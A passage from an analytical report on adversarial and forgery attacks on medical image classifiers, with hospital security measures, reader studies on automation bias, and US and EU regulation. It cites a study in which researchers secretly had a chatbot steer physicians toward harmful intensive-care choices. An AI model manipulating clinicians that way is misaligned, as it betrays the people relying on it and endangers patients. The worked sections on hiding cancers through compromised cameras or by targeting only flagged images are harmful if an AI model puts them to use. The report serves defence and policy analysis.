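Decoy servers give a rough picture of what strangers do when they find a medical image server. The Danish team ran two for 324 days. After it removed traffic unrelated to DICOM, 4,998 sessions remained, including 212 echo requests and 15 searches that tried to list every patient. Twelve of the 15 came from one academic institution, which says on its website that its scans are not malicious. Nobody tried to download an image with the retrieval command the team tracked. Over nine months, Brüggemann and colleagues logged 3,425 DICOM requests on their decoy, of which 87% were echo requests and 12% were searches.

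This suggests curiosity and some interest in patient data, but no visible interest in changing diagnoses. However, the decoys were unlikely to fool a skilled intruder. Shodan had labelled both Danish servers as decoys, and their software imitates only part of a real archive. It is unclear whether the servers would have recorded an attempt to upload an altered scan.

These scans, device reviews and incident records contain no confirmed adversarial attack on a clinical image classifier. There may have been no such attacks, or some may have occurred that nobody had the means to notice.

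The absence of reported attacks is weak evidence that none have occurred if hospitals are unlikely to detect them. If hospitals recognised one attack in every hundred, there would be about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that they would recognise none of 50 attacks. The real detection rate is unknown, but it could well be that low, given what an investigator would need to identify an attack.

Large attacks are also easier to notice than small ones. A classifier with 90% sensitivity misses about 10 of every 100 ill patients, and chance typically moves that number up or down by about three. Staff who watch the totals would not notice if an attacker caused two extra missed cases, but they probably would notice if the classifier labelled all 100 patients healthy. The lack of reports is therefore reasonable evidence against large, crude attacks at hospitals that check their results, but almost no evidence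 against a few careful ones.

One reason to think that adversarial attacks are rare is that criminals already have a profitable way to attack hospitals. In ransomware attacks, intruders encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment to restore them. Keen reports in *Radiology vs. ransomware* that the FBI recorded 460 such attacks on US healthcare organisations in 2025, the most in any critical sector. In the European Union, ransomware accounted for an estimated 71% of the 2024 incidents that disrupted patient care. Ransomware requires no knowledge of the hospital's classifiers, and the victim notices at once, as the attacker intends.

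Keen quotes Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, as saying that there are no published data on successful attacks against hospital radiology departments. Chen also says that such attacks have increased exponentially since 2000, but nobody could establish that without data.

Ransomware can cause severe harm even if every image stays intact. James Whitfill, an executive at an Arizona hospital group, told the 2026 SIIM meeting that after a major attack it may take at least a week just to assess the damage and work out what a clean restoration will need. Hospitals may also shut down unaffected parts of the network to protect them. Radiologists can read images directly on the scanners for a while, but most scanners start deleting old images when their storage fills up.

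An intruder who wants to harm a particular patient also has simpler options than an adversarial perturbation. The intruder could forge the scan itself, as Mirsky and colleagues demonstrated in a hospital, or change a medication dose or written result, which would require no gradients or substitute model. Hospital systems exchange orders, diagnoses and medication doses through the HL7 protocol. Brüggemann and colleagues found 917 HL7 endpoints on the open internet, and only 14 showed any sign of checking who had sent a message. They assume that outsiders could manipulate data on almost all of these endpoints, but they did not test this.

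This argument is convincing when applied to outsiders who want money or disruption, but weaker for people who submit images as part of their work, such as the dishonest clinic in Finlayson and colleagues' fraud examples. Such a clinic has no reason to lock its own files and can alter an image before anyone else sees it. An internet scan would not detect the clinic because it never has to break in.

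### Protecting the image on its way

Hospitals can protect images in transit with encryption, digital signatures and network separation. Each stops a different kind of tampering, and all three depend on the device that captures the image.

DICOM connections can use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption that protects secure websites. The two computers agree on secret keys and use them to encrypt the data and detect changes. Someone who taps the cable between a scanner and the archive cannot read the X-ray or alter it unnoticed. But TLS protects the image only in transit, so an intruder on the gateway, the archive or the AI server can still alter it.

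TLS also does not restrict who may connect. Only 410 of the 9,141 DICOM endpoints in Brüggemann and colleagues' scan supported it, and 66 of those established a working encrypted connection with the researchers, even though the researchers were outsiders. About a quarter of the 410 used now-obsolete versions of TLS.

Leaving TLS off inside a hospital can be reasonable. With TLS, each computer proves its identity with a certificate that expires. Brüggemann and colleagues note that an expired certificate can cut the connection between medical devices, with unpredictable results for patients, and they accept that this risk may outweigh the benefit of TLS on a closed internal network. This reasoning would not apply to a clinic that sends retinal photographs to a cloud service.

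A digital signature can protect the image all the way from the scanner to the receiver. The scanner computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key. The receiver computes the hash again and checks the signature with the matching public key. If even one pixel has changed by one grey level, the hashes differ and the check fails. For this purpose, a signature is much better than the adversarial detectors described earlier, because it detects a perturbation of any size and the attacker cannot evade it by making the image look more typical.

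A signature protects an image only if the receiving system requires a valid one. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the radiologist Benoît Desjardins advises that every receiving system should verify signatures and warn staff when one is missing. Without that warning, an intruder could evade the check by removing the signature. Legitimate processing, such as resizing or compression, also invalidates a signature because it changes the pixels. The AI server therefore has to verify the file before it prepares the image for the classifier, and the signature does not protect the image in the server's memory after that.

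Network separation puts imaging equipment on its own part of the network and blocks connections from elsewhere. A properly separated server would not appear in any count in the table above. Brüggemann and colleagues attribute most of the exposed DICOM systems to mistakes in this separation. Cloud services create more opportunities for such mistakes, and one wrong setting can open a server to the whole internet. Huq and Alves found that cloud providers hosted 31% of the exposed servers in their study. Separation does little against attacks from inside the network, whether they come from an employee, an intruder with a stolen password, or malicious software on a USB stick or a patient's CD.

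If an attacker controls the camera or scanner, these protections can accept an altered image as genuine. The device adds the perturbation before it signs the file, so the signature is valid. TLS delivers the file intact, and the network allows the connection because it comes from an approved machine. Hirano and colleagues' universal patterns would suit this attack. A sticker on the lens would also alter the image before the device signs it. The remaining safeguards are a classifier that resists the perturbation, a second photograph from another device, or a doctor who looks at the image and disagrees with the classifier.

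### The ACR and SIIM guidelines

The American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) issued a joint white paper on cybersecurity in August 2025, which reports from SIIM's 2026 meeting refer to as new guidelines. AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity* says that it replaces a 2019 practice parameter, and quotes the white paper's warning that on-site and cloud systems, including AI, can "create weak points".

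At the 2026 meeting, according to Keen's account, four of the white paper's authors advised departments to lock rooms, disable USB ports, update software promptly, change access rights whenever staff change, and use contracts that require vendors to report breaches and share their logs. Desjardins, one of the four, advised hospitals to assume an attack is already under way. Most of this is ordinary security practice, and much of the session dealt with recovery from ransomware. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438* (Siochi, Balter and colleagues, 2025) also covers how radiology and radiation therapy departments can keep working through an attack.

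Ordinary security measures would help against adversarial perturbations, because the attacker has to gain access to the image like any other intruder. Audit logs may be the most useful measure. A perturbed X-ray looks normal, but the logs could record that an unfamiliar account opened the file between the scanner and the classifier. A hospital could also store a hash of each image as it leaves the scanner and compare it with the hash of the file that the AI server receives.

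In 2026, the ACR's council approved the ACR and SIIM's first practice parameter for imaging AI at its annual meeting. According to AuntMinnie's *ACR, SIIM approve AI practice parameter, launch Assess-AI registry*, it covers the choice of AI tools, evaluation before use, continued monitoring of performance and patient privacy. The evaluation before use would be a natural time to test a classifier on attacked images. Monitoring could reveal a compromised camera that made every patient look healthy, much as the Mayo Clinic's team noticed when one algorithm's weekly runs fell to zero. It would be unlikely to detect an attacker who altered the scans of two or three patients a year.

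## Clinical stakes in reader studies, trials and worked cases

A small perturbation leaves the tumour on the scan, so a radiologist who reads it may still find the tumour. Whether the patient is harmed depends on how much the radiologist trusts the classifier and how fast the disease progresses untreated. The best-known tests of doctors used forged images in which disease had been added or removed. Experiments that pair genuine images with wrong AI advice are closer to a perturbation attack.

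### Lung nodules added and removed

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) built software that adds lung cancer to a CT scan or removes it. The software cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks the centre and uses a generative network to fill the gap. One network was trained on nodules 10 to 16 mm across and fills the gap with a large nodule, while another was trained on harmless specks under 3 mm and fills it with nearly healthy tissue. The software then adds noise similar to the scanner's own and blends the cube back into the scan.

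Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that some had been tampered with. Cancer had been added to 30 of the scans and removed from another 30, and the other 20 were untouched. The radiologists were then told about the attack and given 20 more scans, five with cancer added, five with cancer removed and ten untouched.

| Forgery | Misdiagnosed before the warning | Misdiagnosed after the warning |
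|---|---|---|
| Cancer added | 99% | 60% |
| Cancer removed | 94% | 87% |

In the first round, the radiologists made one mistake in 60 readings of untouched scans, so the forgeries caused nearly all the errors. The exact percentages are less certain. The paper's detailed results show 81 wrong diagnoses in 90 readings of scans with cancer removed, which is 90%, not 94%. The figures after the warning come from 15 readings each, so 60% is nine wrong diagnoses and 87% is 13. The paper also reports success rates of 70% and 90% after the warning, which fit an average that counts a lung cancer detection network as a fourth reader. The forgeries fooled that network every time, according to the paper.

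The warning helped more with added cancers than with removed ones, perhaps because a fake nodule can look odd, while a removed one leaves nothing to examine. One radiologist noticed a pattern that revealed several of the fakes. The three radiologists correctly located two removed nodules but also marked five untouched places as tampered. Cruder forgeries were easy to spot. The team's software pasted ready-made nodules into ten scans, and the one radiologist who checked them identified all ten but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

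Mirsky and colleagues argue that more radiologists would probably not have changed the results, because the three in the study agreed closely with each other. This agreement is weak evidence, since three radiologists with at most seven years of experience can agree and still read scans differently from senior colleagues. A hospital radiologist might also have an earlier scan of the same patient, which would make the disappearance of a large untreated nodule suspicious.

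The team also tested whether an intruder could reach the scans in a working hospital. With the hospital's permission, it hid a small device on the connection between a CT scanner and the archive, then intercepted an unencrypted scan of a medical dummy. The archive's software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the team that its hospitals did not normally encrypt this traffic. An intruder with the same access could add a perturbation as easily as a forged nodule, before any doctor or classifier received the scan.

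### Manipulated mammograms

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, tested a classifier on mammograms forged to add or remove signs of cancer. They used images from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had breast cancer, to train the classifier and two generative networks, one to insert cancerous tissue and one to remove it. On unaltered test images, the classifier was correct for 44 of 74 images with cancer and 319 of 364 without. After the networks altered those 363 correctly classified images, it classified 42 of the 44 cancer images as cancer-free and 209 of the 319 others as cancerous. In total, the forgeries changed 69.1% of its correct answers.

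These answers may not all have been errors, because a classifier that reports a convincingly forged tumour has described the image correctly. The classifier separated forged cancers from forged healthy images better (AUC 0.94) than it separated real cancers from real healthy images (0.82). A classifier that relied only on features radiologists recognise would give the same answers, so adversarial training would not stop this attack. A digital signature from the scanner could expose it.

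Five breast radiologists then judged whether mammograms were real or fake, without making a diagnosis. Half of the images were fake. Between two rounds of about 440 images each, the radiologists studied 100 examples, each showing a real mammogram, its forged version and the difference between the two.

| Radiologist's experience | Fakes spotted, before examples | Real images recognised, before examples | Fakes spotted, after examples | Real images recognised, after examples |
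|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 94% | 70% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 61% | 27% | 65% |

The examples clearly helped only the radiologist with 12 years of experience. The one with 13 years caught more fakes after seeing them but also called about half of the real mammograms fake. Even the best of the five radiologists rejected 5% of real images. At that rate, a programme that screened 10,000 women with one image each would produce 500 false alarms. Radiologists who accept a forged image presumably go on to diagnose what it shows, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

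Image generators now make convincing X-rays without special training. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes an experiment with 17 radiologists from six countries. They first rated the technical quality of a set of X-rays, some of which ChatGPT had generated. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% mentioned AI-generated images. Once they knew that the set contained fakes, they told real from fake with 75% accuracy on average. The fake X-rays did not depict real patients, so a doctor with access to earlier images might have detected them more easily.

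Zhou and colleagues suggest that experts may catch an ordinary perturbation more easily than a forgery, because after an ordinary perturbation the classifier's answer no longer matches what the image shows. When clinicians read Pal and colleagues' altered X-rays for a single disease, they nearly always gave the same reading as before. But this shows only that the signs of disease, or their absence, remained apparent. A doctor might still defer to a classifier with a good record when it disagrees.

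### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that most resembles a perturbation attack. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions, at least a month apart, and decided who needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists had no AI advice the first time. On the other occasions they believed they were evaluating AI programs, but the research team had written the answers and made 12 of them wrong. This resembles an attack because the radiologists received false advice about genuine X-rays, and a perturbed X-ray also looks genuine.

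The false advice called four of the cancers "normal". The five radiologists in the analysis missed 2.7% of these without advice and between 20.7% and 33.0% with it. They missed fewest when the supposed program drew a box around the suspicious area on X-rays it called abnormal, perhaps because the boxes let them give more attention to the other X-rays. But that session always came last, so practice could also explain the improvement. On eight X-rays without cancer that the advice called "abnormal", unnecessary follow-up rose from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0%.

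Four cancers and five radiologists give only 20 readings per session, and the 95% confidence interval for the 33.0% is 21.5% to 46.9%. Larger experiments support the same conclusion. *Augmentation or erosion* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion. The supposed AI gave correct suggestions for the first ten mammograms, to earn the radiologists' trust, and wrong ones for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A wrong rating may be off by only one step on the scale, so it does not necessarily mean a missed cancer.

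Experience protected readers more in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers saw scans on which AI had falsely marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 such scans unremarkable without the AI marks and 7 with them. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable either way.

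Doctors do not always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the second reader was given a wrong first opinion, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI as if it came from a person. Overall accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% versus 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

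Evidence from routine care is harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at a US health system who read 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. After the health system introduced a detection program, the radiologists agreed with 84% of its positive results and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positive results in the first year but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the program was usually right, or stopped checking it so carefully.

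The 97% agreement with the program's negative results does not show that radiologists overlook its misses. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scans show a clot and that the program has 88% sensitivity and 86% specificity, the figures Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite for such software. It would label 786 scans negative, 12 of them wrongly. Radiologists who disagreed with 3% of the negative results would overrule about 24, which could include all 12 missed clots or none of them.

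Chatbots can mislead doctors as well. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, gave 225 physicians a chatbot to help with decisions in neurological intensive care. When the team secretly instructed the chatbot to steer the physicians towards harmful options, the physicians chose one at 49% of the decision points, compared with 2% when it steered them towards correct ones. Only two physicians suspected systematic manipulation. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial that randomly assigned 44 physicians to receive either error-free ChatGPT suggestions or ones with deliberate errors. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but the group given flawed suggestions still scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. These results are weak evidence about image classifiers, which return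 a label without a supporting argument. They could become relevant if an altered image misled a vision-language model that then explained its wrong diagnosis to the doctor.

None of the experiments on advice used attacked images. Ordinary classifiers often miss faint cancers that people also miss, whereas a perturbation can make a classifier miss an obvious one. Doctors should find that error easier to catch. But in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, radiologists rarely missed the four cancers without advice, so the cancers must have been fairly obvious, and wrong advice still made the radiologists miss them a fifth to a third of the time.

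Other differences between the experiments and practice could make real attacks harder to catch. The experimental advice was wrong for 13% of the X-rays and 30% of the later mammograms, often enough to make a careful reader wary. Doctors would still trust a classifier that an attacker disturbs only a few times a year. Cancer is also rare in real screening, so a doctor who sees a "normal" result has less reason to look again than a reader in a study where half the patients have cancer.

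### How the classifier's role changes the risk

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* lists three uses of AI in mammography: replacing one of the two radiologists who normally read each mammogram, sorting mammograms by risk, and advising a radiologist during the reading. The experiments above mostly concern advice during reading, where a false "normal" result can lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis.

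When a classifier replaces one of the two radiologists reading a mammogram, an attack on it does less damage if the remaining radiologist does not see its answer before deciding. If the radiologist reports a suspicious area that the classifier misses, the disagreement normally goes to a further review. The patient loses a reliable second opinion, but the attack does not influence the radiologist's reading. Showing the radiologist the classifier's answer first weakens this protection.

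Triage changes which scans doctors read first, or how many doctors read them. In the hospitals that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, a positive result moved the scan to the top of the queue with an orange alert, while a negative one left it where it was. A perturbation that hid a clot would therefore delay the diagnosis, and might also reassure the radiologist who read the scan. An attacker could also make the classifier flag many scans without clots, so that patients with real clots waited behind them.

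In autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease (diabetic retinopathy), a specialist examines the patients whom the classifier refers and can correct a false positive. Nobody examines the patients it sends home, so an attacker who wants to hide disease has to deceive only the classifier.

A phone app for skin lesions may also be used without a doctor reviewing its results. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports on a study of nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, who used an AI dermatology tool that explained its reasoning. The tool's wrong answers had much less influence on people with more clinical training. People without that training, who are the most likely to rely on such an app at home, are therefore also the least likely to notice when it is wrong.

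### A worked screening case

Suppose that a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 60 have cancer, and that the classifier finds 48 of the 60. An attacker then alters some of the images to hide cancer. The number of cancers that the programme misses because of the attack is

extra missed cancers = 48 × share of images attacked × attack success × share not caught by a person

If the attacker alters 10% of images, the attack works 90% of the time and a person catches half of the resulting errors, the answer is 48 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 2. The attack success rate stays at 90% in the other rows:

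| Images attacked | Errors that a person catches | Extra missed cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Half | 2 |
| 10% | None, because nobody reviews the images | 4 |
| All | Half | 22 |
| All | None, because nobody reviews the images | 43 |

These cancers are in addition to the 12 that the classifier misses without any attack. A compromised camera could perturb every image by adding a universal pattern.

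The least certain number in the worked case is the share of errors that a person catches. With the miss rates from Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, an attack on every image would hide 9 to 14 cancers instead of 22. The cancers in that experiment were easy to see on the X-rays, so the result could be worse for fainter disease. Bernstein and colleagues cite an older mammography experiment in which readers using detection software found only 21% of the cancers that the software had missed, while readers without it found 46%. If people caught only 21% of the errors, an attack on every image would hide 34 cancers.

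The formula also treats the attack's success and the doctor's chance of catching the error as independent, but a faint cancer may be both easier to hide from the classifier and harder for a doctor to see. Suppose the attack works on 80% of the obvious cancers, which make up half of the 48, and doctors catch 80% of those errors. For the faint half, suppose the attack always works and doctors catch only 20% of the errors. The averages are still 90% and 50%, and the number of missed cancers rises only from 22 to 23.

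An attacker who can choose which images to alter needs to alter far fewer of them. Suppose the classifier also wrongly flags 440 of the 9,940 people without cancer, so it flags 488 people in all. An attacker with a copy of the classifier could run it first and alter only those 488 images, less than 5% of the total. This would hide as many cancers as altering all 10,000.

Attacks that create false alarms affect more people than attacks that hide cancer, but they are easier to notice. If the attacker altered 10% of the images of the 9,500 healthy people whom the classifier would otherwise clear, with the same 90% success, the classifier would flag another 855 people. Staff could hardly overlook the rise in its total from 488 to 1,343, whereas hiding cancer in a random 10% of the images that contain it would remove only about four flags. If staff did miss the rise, and reviewers corrected half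 of the errors, about 430 healthy people would still have follow-up tests they didn't need.

### What patients lose without a sound tool

An attack can also harm patients whose images nobody has altered, by making doctors distrust the classifier. *Position* (2025), a paper on human factors in attacks on AI, argues that users who see repeated errors stop relying on a model, after which the attack can no longer influence their decisions. Patients would then also lose the benefit of the model's correct advice.

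A Swedish trial gives some idea of that loss. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI support did not increase the rate of false alarms.

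The percentages depend on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. From these figures, we can estimate that AI-supported screening found about 64 cancers per 10,000 women and standard reading about 50. A programme that withdrew the AI and went back to two radiologists might therefore find about 14 fewer cancers per 10,000 women screened.

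In the worked case, an attack on 10% of the images hid about two cancers per 10,000 people. On these rough figures, an attacker would have to alter about 65% of the images before withdrawing the classifier became the better choice. This comparison assumes that the programme cannot repair the weakness, that a person still catches half of the errors, and that the attacker does not target the images the classifier would have flagged. A hospital that found a compromised camera could disconnect it and keep the classifier running on the others.

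It is unclear how much the 14 women would lose. The difference in interval cancers was only about two per 10,000 and could be due to chance. Finding some of the extra cancers at the next screening instead might have done no harm, and others might never have caused illness. The AI group did have fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 against 89, but Gommers and colleagues present these numbers as descriptive.

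Because the AI in the trial chose whether one or two radiologists read each case, a perturbation that lowered a woman's risk score could remove one radiologist from her case and withhold the marks that would have helped the other. Gommers and colleagues measured performance on ordinary images, so the 80.5% figure does not apply to a programme under attack.

### Cancer, malaria and retinal disease

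The worked case counts errors, but the harm from each error varies with the disease:

| Disease | If the classifier misses it | If the classifier reports it wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Treatment may start months or years late | More scans, and sometimes a biopsy or surgery |
| Malaria | Severe illness or death can follow within days | Needless drugs, while the real cause of the fever goes untreated |
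| Diabetic retinopathy | Sight may deteriorate permanently before the next check | A needless visit to a specialist |

Women in Sweden are usually screened for breast cancer every 1.5 to 2 years, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. If screening misses a woman's cancer, she could wait that long for another chance at detection, unless she notices symptoms first. False positives can also do serious harm. In the study by Mirsky and colleagues, the radiologists' consensus was that a third of the patients whose scans were forged to show lung cancer needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all of them needed follow-up.

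Acute diseases leave less time to correct a mistake. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite death rates of more than 30% for untreated lung clots and less than 10% for treated ones. At those rates, missing the clots in ten patients would be expected to cause at least two deaths that treatment would have prevented. Severe malaria is similarly urgent, and a clinic that relies on a phone-based reader may have no expert to repeat the test. A false positive for malaria can also be dangerous if the patient has a bacterial infection that needs other drugs.

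A malaria attack may be harder than the laboratory results suggest. The classifiers in the malaria study labelled single blood cells, but a doctor needs one answer for the patient. If a device wrongly labelled 2% of healthy cells as infected, it would count about 20 "infected" cells in every 1,000 healthy ones, so its cut-off for reporting malaria would have to be higher than that. An attacker would have to change enough cell images to move the total across the cut-off. The 0% accuracy under PGD suggests that an attacker with full access could do this, but it measures errors per cell, not per patient.

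Retinal disease usually progresses slowly enough for the next screening to correct a chance error. That safeguard fails if an attacker keeps control of the camera. If results were independent from year to year, a classifier that missed 10% of patients with disease at each annual screening would miss only one in 1,000 three years running. An attack that succeeded 90% of the time would leave 73% undiagnosed after three screenings.

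## Regulatory requirements for adversarial robustness

In both the United States and the European Union, a manufacturer must address security risks before it can sell a medical image classifier, and official texts in both places name adversarial inputs among those risks. Neither set of rules specifies which attack to run, how large a perturbation to allow or how many diagnoses must remain correct, so a manufacturer could follow them quite closely without measuring robust accuracy.

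### Cyber devices in US law

Since March 2023, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to new applications for "cyber devices", meaning devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which explains how to comply, counts even a USB port as the ability to connect to the internet. Almost any phone-based reader, networked camera or hospital AI server would qualify.

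The manufacturer must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, along with a list of the device's software components. It must also maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. These include releasing regular patches for known unacceptable vulnerabilities and faster ones for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks.

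The guidance is not binding, but two of its recommendations matter for perturbations. Manufacturers should assume that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter the data on it, so they cannot dismiss the risk to an unencrypted X-ray by pointing to the hospital's firewall. They should also judge a security risk by how easily someone could exploit it, because past incidents do not show how likely an attack is. The lack of confirmed attacks on clinical classifiers would therefore be a weak argument in an application.

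The recommended tests suit ordinary software better than classifiers. In fuzz testing, testers feed a program malformed or unexpected inputs to see whether it misbehaves. In penetration testing, they look for security flaws and try to exploit them. The guidance lists "robustness" only under malformed and unexpected inputs, but a perturbed X-ray is a valid file with plausible pixel values. Even a fuzz test that changed pixels at random would probably miss a weakness to adversarial perturbations, because random noise seldom fools a classifier that PGD defeats. A skilled penetration tester could attack the classifier, but the guidance does not specifically recommend this.

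### Model evasion in the FDA's draft on AI

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, lists seven AI risks, including model evasion, in which attackers alter inputs to cause wrong classifications. As possible defences, the agency suggests adversarial training and strict checks that the input conforms to expected patterns. Manufacturers that use adversarial training should explain how they manage any loss of accuracy.

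The minimum tests are again fuzz and penetration testing. In the draft, the FDA also asks manufacturers to explain how their tests address the risks to the model. Manufacturers would struggle to do this for evasion without attacking the classifier, so an FDA reviewer could reasonably ask for the results of such an attack. The suggested input checks offer less protection than adversarial training, since a perturbed image can have the right format, size and brightness.

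The document was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA had listed completing it as a second-tier priority for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has made it a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027.

The draft may already be affecting reviews. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a dramatic increase in the agency's security questions about AI devices since the draft appeared. The firm's examples concern data control, data poisoning and access to personal data, so they do not show that reviewers ask about perturbed images.

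Many imaging devices reach the US market through the 510(k) pathway, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The FDA considers whether the new device has risks or vulnerabilities that the older one lacked. If both use ordinary neural networks, their shared vulnerability to adversarial attacks may not show up in this comparison. The agency can still act on a newly discovered threat. In one of its examples, it would probably reject alarm software that lacked the encryption needed to protect against a recently identified attack.

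Hospitals may not learn the result even if a manufacturer tests for evasion. The FDA's draft recommends that public summaries describe the type of model, the data and the statistical uncertainty of the model's predictions, but it does not recommend reporting accuracy under attack. Mitra and colleagues found that most existing summaries lack an adequate account of security assessment.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

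The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law and mentions adversarial examples by name. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Their protections must include, "where appropriate", measures against inputs designed to make the model make a mistake.

Article 15 treats adversarial inputs as a cybersecurity problem and uses "robustness" mainly for resilience to errors and faults. A manufacturer could therefore report a "robustness" figure that covers blurred images but not attacks. The article also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", so it is unclear how fully it covers attacks by a dishonest clinic that is authorised to submit images.

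A medical device counts as high-risk if the Medical Device Regulation requires a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products, to assess it. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that only a narrow group of devices that manufacturers can certify themselves may fall outside the high-risk rules. The 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires software development to follow the state of the art in risk management and information security, but does not mention adversarial examples.

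The two laws apply together, and the notified body checks both sets of requirements in one procedure. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, warns that its members may need a new designation under the AI Act before they can do this. It also complains that legislators have made little use of almost two years.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed these duties. For AI in medical devices, they now apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amendment also allows the European Commission to limit an AI Act requirement where product law already provides equivalent protection. Equivalent protection would be hard to show for adversarial examples, since the Medical Device Regulation does not mention them.

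A separate proposal could have a larger effect. DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* describes a plan, still under negotiation in spring 2026, to remove AI medical devices from the high-risk rules, though the Commission could later bring them back. If the EU adopted this plan, Article 15 might not apply to these devices at all in 2028.

If the duties do take effect, hospitals should get more information than they have now, though its usefulness will depend on how providers test their systems. Article 13 of the Act requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system.

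### Shared terms but no shared test

The NIST taxonomy gives manufacturers and regulators a common vocabulary. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage at which they occur. For example, a manufacturer can use its terms to report that a device was tested for white-box evasion but not for poisoning. The taxonomy is voluntary, covers AI in general and does not define a passing test result.

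The FDA has recognised a more specific document, AAMI CR515:2025, on cybersecurity considerations unique to medical devices that use machine learning. Manufacturers can cite recognised documents in their applications, but they do not have to use them. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance also names three general software security standards that may partly satisfy its testing recommendations.

Outside medicine, the international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to assess neural networks with formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check whether a network has a given property. The user still has to decide which property to prove and for how large a perturbation. The European standards meant to turn the AI Act's requirements into technical solutions are late, and the European Union gives this delay as one reason for the 2026 amendment.

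### What a robustness report would need to state

A useful report would give enough detail for another laboratory to repeat the test and for a hospital to judge whether it applies to its own equipment:

| Item | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation budget | Largest change in grey levels, bit depth, and where in the image's path the testers made it | ε = 0.02 can mean five grey levels, or about one if it applies to rescaled values |
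| Attack | Name, number and size of steps, attacker's knowledge, and any changes for a two-class task | A weak attack makes a fragile classifier look robust |
| Adaptive testing | Whether the attack took account of every defence in the product | Detectors can catch nearly all ordinary attacks and miss ones designed to evade them |
| Errors under attack | Sensitivity and specificity at the product's own cut-off, with the number of patients | Overall accuracy can stay high when the classifier misses every ill patient |
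| Hardware and software | Released version, number format, processor, and resizing and compression steps | A 32-bit research copy may behave differently from the 8-bit version on a phone |
| Checks on the attack | Results at several budgets, including a very large one | If accuracy rises with the budget, or never approaches zero, the attack is probably failing |

The number of ill patients in the test set matters as much as the choice of attack. If a classifier detects disease in 40 of 50 attacked images from ill patients, its sensitivity under attack is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. With 400 of 500, the interval narrows to about 76% to 83%. The report for a malaria classifier should count patients as well as cells, because clinicians make treatment decisions for each patient.

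A manufacturer could document a test attack on the classifier in its penetration test report, without creating a new kind of document. The FDA already recommends that these reports describe the testers' independence and expertise, the scope and duration of the work, the methods and the findings.

### The case against a fixed threshold

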